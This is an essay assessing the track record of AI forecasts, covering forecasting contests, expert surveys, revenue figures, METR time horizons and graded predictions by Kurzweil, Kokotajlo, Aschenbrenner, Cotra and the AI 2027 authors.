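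The AI companies' revenue is the strongest economic evidence for rapid change. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year up to 2025, and Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in the same month, twice its level in 2025. These figures are unaudited. The 2026 figures are also annualized, meaning they scale a recent period's sales up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, that gives a higher number than the past year's actual sales, and revenue may not stay at that rate if customers leave.

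Together the two companies' sales come to about $105 billion a year, roughly a tenth of 1% of the world economy. Their growth rate fits forecasts of rapid change, but their sales are still small enough to fit slow diffusion. Revenue also measures what customers spend on AI, which can rise much faster than what they get out of it. At the company that set out to double its output, monthly spending per developer on its main coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

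If a developer costs a company well over $100,000 a year, a fairly modest gain in output justifies $10,000 in AI fees, so spending can grow quickly for some time before customers demand larger results. But if the two companies' combined revenue tripled in each of the next two years, it would approach 1% of world output. Customers probably wouldn't keep paying that much unless AI had raised their productivity enough to show up in national statistics.

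## Forecasting contests and expert surveys

Revenue growth on that scale surprised even people who expected AI to advance quickly. Around the start of 2025, several hundred of them predicted what the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be at the end of the year. Their median forecast was about half the true figure. The organisers had fixed the question, the date and the method for settling it in advance, so anyone can check the size of the error.

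Contests usually ask for probabilities and score them by a rule that rewards honesty. One common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

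The last term doesn't depend on p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Answering 50% to every question gives a penalty of 0.25 each time. A forecast of 2.3% gives a penalty of almost zero if the event doesn't happen and 0.95 if it does.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

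| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems with free-form answers) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images that an attacker has altered) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. In 2021, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected AI to solve just over half by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt, but AI reached that level three years earlier than they expected.

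Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which probably explains part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which used a tool without this limit. A MATH score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Chance affected the size of the error, though. One system, Minerva, raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%, and its results came out on the day the question closed. If they had come out a day later, the official result for 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The same forecasters would still have been far too low for the following year, when they predicted 21% and the result was 69.6%. Extrapolating a trend line would also have given far too low a forecast, because when MATH appeared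 in early 2021, scores were rising only slowly with model size.

Forecasters did better in the second round. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) scored forecasts that several groups made in the summer of 2022, when they could already have known about Minerva. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

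The 69.6% also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that set the record included another technique that added about ten points, but that gain didn't count because the technique used training data that the rules excluded. A few weeks after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a program that runs code. That result would not have counted even before the deadline, because the organisers had ruled out calculators.

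### The tournament of 2022

The superforecasters whose inputs moved Cotra's model to about 2090 were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, argued with those who disagreed and revised their answers.

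When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of the AI tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
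| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. How much stronger the evidence from four surprises is depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If a single development, such as better language models, would have produced all four or none, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The second case is probably much closer to the truth, because the same few models set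 most of the records. The four results still count against the superforecasters, but only about as much as one or two bad misses would.

The same people expected far too much of green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low forecasts. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

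FRI also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. Extrapolation did respectably, but most of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events outside AI. The no-change rule was wrong on all four AI questions.

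### A survey of people who expected a lot

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, recruited 421 people for its 2025 survey, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025 and what actually happened.

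| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
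| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters showed no consistent tendency to underestimate AI on the five tests. They were very close on two, too low on two and too high on one. Their uncertainty was about right. Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and these ranges contained it between 70% and 87% of the time on the tests, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

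The close results make the forecasters look a little more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July, so the final scores came from a slightly different test than the one people had made predictions about.

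Extending each company's revenue trend would have improved the revenue forecasts. The starting figure was out of date because its OpenAI portion dated from August 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion. Many respondents assumed the combined total would grow two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Multiplying it by ten and OpenAI's by three gives a total of $25.5 billion, much closer to the result. Epoch AI suspects that the Cybench forecasts also missed partly because some people stressed the test's difficulty and didn't extend its trend.

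The survey's questions about danger used OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% for the same change in autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier scores average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many respondents correctly expected that models would not invent new kinds of threat, but didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with known ones. Three linked questions are a tiny sample, and they concern a company's judgement of what its products could do, so they don't show whether forecasters misjudge how much harm people suffer.

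The entries for AI Digest's 2026 survey closed in January, and its questions resolve at the end of the year.

### The expert panel and the trend line

FRI has since replaced one-off tournaments with a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions about once a month. LEAP began in 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

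In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. By the time the institute published the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A commenter pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. Experts had therefore expected about two correct answers in 2026 and five by 2030, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had solved only one each but three between them, so the advance in what AI could do collectively was smaller than the scores suggest, although the forecast was still wrong by four years.

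The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons can be compared directly with a trend line. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and when that length would reach 8 hours. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The first three rows below come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The other rows project that record forward from 20 April, using doubling times that METR had published earlier.

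| | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Date of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Public (median) | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts (median) | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Doubling every 204 days | 3.6 hours | August 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 10.9 hours | November 2026 |

Experts and superforecasters gave almost exactly what METR's original 80% trend implies for the end of 2026, but their forecasts for the end of 2030 fell below it. The median expert forecast rose from 3.4 hours to 8 hours between those dates, which is about one and a quarter doublings in four years, or one roughly every three years. The median expert therefore expected the trend to hold for eight months and then become more than five times slower. Experts may have had reasons for this, such as a shortage of computation or doubts about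 whether METR could keep measuring. But a similar forecast of an early slowdown, based on the simple sigmoid of Ge and colleagues, had just proved wrong.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that horizon doubles only every 204 days, it will reach about 7 hours by the end of December, twice the experts' median. The two faster trends may be too steep, because METR estimated them for 50% reliability, and the 80% horizon has fallen further behind the 50% horizon in recent models. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was already above the old trend by September.

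A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. The top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, nearly double the median expert's forecast.

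One of the panel's best-known results is the set of probabilities FRI published for its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, but panelists' answers may not have been probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* noticed that the questionnaire had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the closest match. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will pick "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 30% chance that everybody will. FRI agreed to correct a related error. It had reported the figures as the chance that each scenario would happen, rather than the chance that it would be the best match of the three.

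### Dates for general AI

Nobody can score forecasts of general AI yet, so surveys of them mainly measure what experts believe and how stable those beliefs are. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest of these surveys, polling researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24, which doesn't fit Platt's joke that advanced AI always stays thirty years ahead.

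The wording of the question matters almost as much. The same researchers dated the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though occupations consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore adoption, so part of the gap must come from the wording. Even with the same definition, the form of the question can move the date by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts are earlier when people are asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50% than when they are asked for the chance by a given year.

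The choice of respondents makes a similar difference. Half of AI Digest's readers expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 2047 for essentially the same definition.

LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert's date of 2050, which news reports tend to cite, assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI asked for the chance of that first, and the median expert put it at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which on the experts' other answers (25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065) happens in the late 2050s. LEAP's experts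 therefore date an easier achievement about ten years later than AI Impacts' researchers date a harder one, which suggests that any single year is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

LEAP's experts sound less cautious on a question closer to transformative AI itself. FRI asked them how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave 35% to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). They thus saw about a one-in-three chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, although their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. Perhaps they think AI can transform the economy before it can do every office job, or perhaps they didn't check their answers to two unfamiliar questions against each other.

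Metaculus updates continuously, so it shows how a crowd responds to news. Sarma and colleagues report that its median forecasts for both weak and strong versions of AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the stronger version, whose criteria include robotics. The date for the stronger version had moved slightly later, from about 2030, during a year when METR's horizons grew faster than before. Forecasters may have decided that software progress is weaker evidence about robotics than they had thought.

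#### Measuring how far the field has come

In 2012, Robin Hanson surveyed experts about past progress in their own specialties, which they knew more about, instead of asking them when human-level AI would arrive. If a specialty had come 10% of the way in twenty years, the other 90% would take another 180 years at the same pace. The survey led him to estimate that human-level AI was a century or more away.

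The method draws on experience instead of speculation, but it has two weaknesses. Experts have no unit for measuring the distance to human ability, so a figure of 10% is an impression. The calculation also assumes a constant pace. If the last twenty years covered 10% of the way and the pace doubles every ten years, the remaining 90% will take about 30 years, instead of the 180 needed at a constant pace. In 2012, researchers were just starting to increase the computation used for their largest models several-fold a year, a change that their experience of the previous two decades could not reflect.

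### How far the misses generalize

Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), calls AI a forecasting anomaly. Specialized AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, yet he writes that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI every year. In his latest example, from the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI announced a result on one of them, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, the forecast will have been far off. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040.

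Some experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem, and the choice of questions partly supports their view. Contests tend to use new, hard tests, whose scores start near the bottom of the S-shaped curve and can rise steeply with little warning. The contests also count the best result from any system, and companies train their models to do well on closely watched tests. A contest about the reliability of an average product would probably have produced fewer upward surprises, as the slower progress on altered images suggests.

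The forecasters could still have allowed for selection, though, since they knew which tests they were predicting, and AI Digest's respondents mostly did. Those respondents were also far more optimistic about AI than superforecasters usually are, so their good results in 2025 may reflect skill or just a year in which events happened to match their outlook.

Outside mathematics and programming, forecasters have a short and mixed record. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. FRI has also asked LEAP about losses from cybercrime and deaths from an AI catastrophe, but those forecasts can't be checked yet. Revenue, an imperfect measure of adoption, is the only one here with a clear result. The frequent underestimates of test scores are therefore weak grounds for moving a forecast of economic transformation earlier by the same amount.

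Accuracy over a few years also does not identify whom to believe about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on existential risks this century. In AI Digest's survey, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the tests about as well as those who expected it later. Both comparisons had little chance of finding a difference, because the tournament's superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and the survey contained hardly any real sceptics, with 90% of respondents expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

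Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks the scores are a good measure of progress towards it and the other doesn't. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil as an example. Their forecasts would differ only on questions about general ability or economic effects, and the tournament has a few of these that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

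## How named forecasts turned out

Most well-known forecasts about AI come from books, essays and interviews, not forecasting contests, so whoever grades them has to decide what the forecaster meant. For example, a reader who graded Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* had to treat the remark that in 2022 "the hype is building" as a prediction, though almost nothing that happened that year could have proved it wrong.

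People also remember their successful forecasts more easily than their failed ones. In March 2025, Amodei told an audience that people like him had predicted in 2019 that models would earn billions of dollars and help write code within five years (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). That may be true, but he gave no dated record to check it against. Forecasters who grade themselves tend to be lenient, especially if they sell the product they are forecasting. Outside graders can have a stake too, because many have published competing forecasts.

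Calling a forecast "right" or "wrong" also doesn't show where it failed. A forecaster can be wrong about the rate, if a quantity grows faster or slower than expected. They can be wrong about the threshold, if the quantity reaches the expected level without bringing the expected ability. They can also be wrong about the social consequences, if the ability arrives but people, companies or governments respond differently than expected.

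### From Simon to Kurzweil

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. They couldn't by 1985 and still can't. Simon had seen early programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and he assumed that other kinds of work would soon follow. He underestimated how much more capable machines would have to be to do that work. In the late 1950s, he and Allen Newell had made a narrower forecast, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty, so they were right that a computer could do it but wrong about how soon.

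In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 statements about the future of AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to old ones that had already failed. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to keep them from dying.

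These findings are a good reason to distrust an expert who offers a date without an argument. They count less against trend extrapolation, because most of the 95 predictions did not extend a measured quantity. Armstrong and Sotala thought predicted dates were more reliable when progress needs steady work than when it needs a new insight. Much of the disagreement about AI since 2020 is over whether scaling has turned AI from a problem that needs new insight into one that needs steady work.

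Ray Kurzweil did extrapolate, and estimates of his accuracy vary widely depending on who grades him. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. In 2010 he counted 147 predictions in that description and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. "Essentially correct" included things he expected to happen within a year or two of the deadline. Armstrong then asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions from the same book, and they judged roughly half true or partly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged more than half simply false. The software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

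The graders used different lists, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap between 7% and 86% is too wide to come from sampling alone. Many of Kurzweil's sentences describe a technology without specifying how many people will use it, so a generous grader can count a prototype as a success. His forecasts about hardware were more accurate than those about how people would use it. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform about a trillion calculations a second by 2009, which was close. He also expected people to produce most of their text by speaking to a computer, but they still typed most of it.

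### Recent claims and results

Forecasts from the past five years are easier to check because their deadlines are closer and many are quantitative. The table covers *AI 2027* and forecasts by Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Cotra, Amodei and Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic. Outcomes are as of December 2026.

| Claim | Date | Method | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: by 2025, AI works at length before answering and acts as an agent | August 2021 | Reasoning about the next uses of text predictors | Reasoning models from 2024, agents from 2025 | Right |
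| Kokotajlo: AI propaganda helps split the internet into rival systems by 2026 | August 2021 | Reasoning about political incentives | No such split | Wrong about society |
| Aschenbrenner: effective compute grows about tenfold a year | June 2024 | Trend extrapolation | About 10.7-fold, on uncertain estimates | Right about the rate |
| Aschenbrenner: a big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | June 2024 | Revenue doubling every six months | Anthropic at about $65 billion in July | Too early |
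| *AI 2027*: AI surpasses the best programmers by March 2027 | April 2025 | Scenario supported by a model | 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, by its authors' grading | Not due, behind schedule |
| Schrittwieser: AI works alone for a full day by mid-2026 | September 2025 | METR's trend | About 12 hours in February at 50% success, 3 hours in May at 80% | Right at 50%, wrong at 80% |
| Cotra: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | METR's trend, raised slightly | About 40 hours | Too low |
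| Amodei: 90% on SWE-bench within a year | November 2024 | Extrapolation by eye | 81% | Too high |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | Observation of recent progress | About half of Anthropic's code after seven months | Wrong |
| Amodei: powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 | November 2024 | Extrapolation by eye | Not yet | Open, behind schedule |

These forecasts are not a random sample. People still discuss *What 2026 Looks Like* partly because so much of it came true, and nobody has collected the equally detailed scenarios from 2021 that failed.

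### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had considered what people could do with technology that already existed. A model that predicts text well can be trained to produce it, which gives a chatbot. The next step is to let the model search the web and write notes to itself while working out an answer. After that, several copies can divide a task and check one another's work, an arrangement he called a "bureaucracy". He forecast the growth of the models by extrapolating trends, drawing on Cotra's work. He admits that he was lucky to get the exact years right.

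He was better at predicting what developers would build than how they would build it. He expected companies to create agents by training language models on games, particularly the negotiation game Diplomacy. Instead, they trained the agents on mathematics, programming and web research. He told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, since a model needs a lot of computation to process a video game and few customers would pay for it.

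*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the closest thing to an independent audit. Its grader extracted 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024 and scored each as right, wrong, or ambiguous and partly right. The totals below come from adding up the post's rows, because its printed totals are slightly off.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
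| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average calculated from the rows is 1.34, a little below the 1.43 stated in the post. An earlier audit gave Isaac Asimov 0.82, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, which is much harder.

The grader spent about an hour on the exercise and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some of the verdicts are debatable. One of the predictions he listed as most impressive was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier counts it as partly wrong because developers did train some. Another was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The grader first compared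 this with a model that had used less than a tenth as much, which was poor evidence for the prediction. A commenter then pointed out that Grok-2 had used 3 × 10^25, which is much closer.

He found the technical claims more accurate than the social ones, and the interview supports that assessment. Kokotajlo expected many new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse. He also expected propaganda and censorship by AI to drive political groups onto separate internets. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, though he added that its extent is hard to measure.

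Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world, but Kokotajlo disagreed. He had predicted no self-driving cars and no effect of AI on GDP by 2026, and he had expected fewer people to use chatbots than now do. His forecast about chip factories is therefore weak evidence of a general bias in his work. His social errors went in both directions, so a simple correction, such as adding five years to every social forecast, would not have fixed them.

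#### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is also written one year at a time, but with more numbers. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives later that year. The authors compare dates to measure how fast the real world is moving relative to the scenario. If the real world takes twelve months to reach a level that the scenario reached in eight, its pace is 8/12, or 67%, of the scenario's.

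At the start of 2026, the authors estimated that the quantities they had predicted for 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. If this continued, AI would be able to automate coding in 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Simple arithmetic gives the same result, since the 23 months between the scenario's publication and March 2027 become 35 months at that pace, ending in March 2028. Later in 2026, the authors raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for their calculations.

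The increase from 65% to 75% is no larger than the effect of changes in the grading method, so it does not show that AI caught up with the scenario. The first grading averaged over categories such as computation, revenue and test scores. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75% even then, because seven of the fifteen were about computation, which was closer to schedule. The second grading also left out predictions whose dates had passed.

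The largest numerical miss in AI 2027 was public concern about AI, which barely rose in the survey its authors had chosen. They also expected China to merge its AI projects and put far more effort into acquiring computation by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. AI 2027 put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. These errors matter because the scenario's later events depend on a race between two governments. AI 2027 was more accurate about agents, predicting that personal assistants would struggle to attract users while coding agents began to change programming. Both happened in 2025.

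If the forecast for March 2027 proves wrong, that alone would not refute what the authors believed. Kokotajlo's median date had moved to 2028 before publication, and Lifland's was later still. They presented 2027 as roughly the most likely year, which can come well before the median when a forecaster thinks very late dates are possible.

In June 2025, a critic who blogs as titotal examined the model behind the date and objected most strongly to its "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the previous one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 months, so the starting time horizon hardly affects the forecast.

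| Doublings needed | Constant four months | Each doubling 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 21 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 26 months |
| 30 | 120 months | 26.5 months |

An AI that starts with a horizon a million times shorter needs twenty more doublings to reach the same level, but on the last curve, where doublings keep getting shorter, it gets there only five months later. The forecast from such a model depends mostly on how quickly doublings are assumed to shorten, which the data of early 2025 could not establish.

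The authors also conceded that the time-horizon curve published with the scenario did not come from their full model. They had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last, and had chosen that figure so the curve would reach superhuman coding at roughly the right time. New AI systems then landed on this curve, which made the forecast look more precise than it was. A curve from the full model would have been lower, and the same systems would have been slightly ahead of it, so the mistake did not exaggerate the speed of AI.

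One reader of titotal's critique questioned the "superhuman coder" threshold instead. If AI does not generalize beyond the clean, automatically scored tasks behind METR's trend, it might reach that threshold on time and still struggle with open-ended work. In that case, the scenario's research explosion would not follow.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner called his method in *Situational Awareness* "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, so together they multiply effective compute by ten each year. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", through techniques such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools. He thought it would contribute roughly as much again, with wide error bars.

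To illustrate what this growth would mean for models' abilities, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027, and found it "strikingly plausible" that models would then do the work of an AI researcher. He wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

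Aschenbrenner's rates have held up well. Alexander corrected Cotra's forecast using growth of 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's figure, though the half that comes from algorithmic progress is very uncertain. By June 2025, global AI spending, chip production and electricity demand were also close to his projections. But his curve implied a single training cluster of about 300,000 top-end chips by then, and the largest that companies had disclosed had 100,000 to 150,000.

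He forecast revenue by extending OpenAI's early trend, in which revenue doubled every six months. He supposed that a big technology company would reach $10 billion a year in early 2025 and concluded that one would reach $100 billion around mid-2026. His own assumptions imply a slightly later date, since a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. Anthropic was at about $65 billion in July 2026 and, at his doubling rate, would reach $100 billion in less than four more months. The error is small for a two-year forecast of something that grows this fast.

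The comparison with children is the weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument. Critics objected that abilities which develop together in a child do not develop together in a model, so a model has no single age to extrapolate from. AI systems later earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025, for example, but it took until May 2026 for a Claude model to finish *Pokémon Red*, a video game that many ten-year-olds complete. If human ages do not correspond to fixed levels of model ability, Aschenbrenner could be right about every input, including the growth rates, and still be wrong about how much growth it takes to reach "AI researcher". The deadline for his claim about researchers is still a year away.

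### Forecasts from METR's chart

Schrittwieser and Cotra forecast the time horizon itself. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a blog post from September 2025, Schrittwieser argued that people were concluding from AI's current mistakes that progress had stopped, much as many had dismissed the early growth of Covid-19. He predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Extending METR's original trend from o3 gives the same date. Eight hours is 2.1 doublings above o3's 110 minutes, and at 207 days per doubling, the trend reaches it around 30 June 2026.

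Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at 50% success in February, more than four months early. At 80% success, the longest horizon on METR's chart by May was a little over three hours. Anyone who took "work autonomously for full days" to mean that a manager could assign the work and rely on the result would have been disappointed in mid-2026.

Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. He based this on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI's work with that of their peers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons in December 2025, which satisfies the forecast on that test. But each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, so the result doesn't establish that the model could replace the expert. Good image classification,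 similarly, did not replace radiologists.

In January, Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon was then just under five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

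By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours) and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by December.

Cotra also had a theoretical reason. People can rarely divide a one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, among several workers, but they usually break a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to complete projects that take years. She doubted this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

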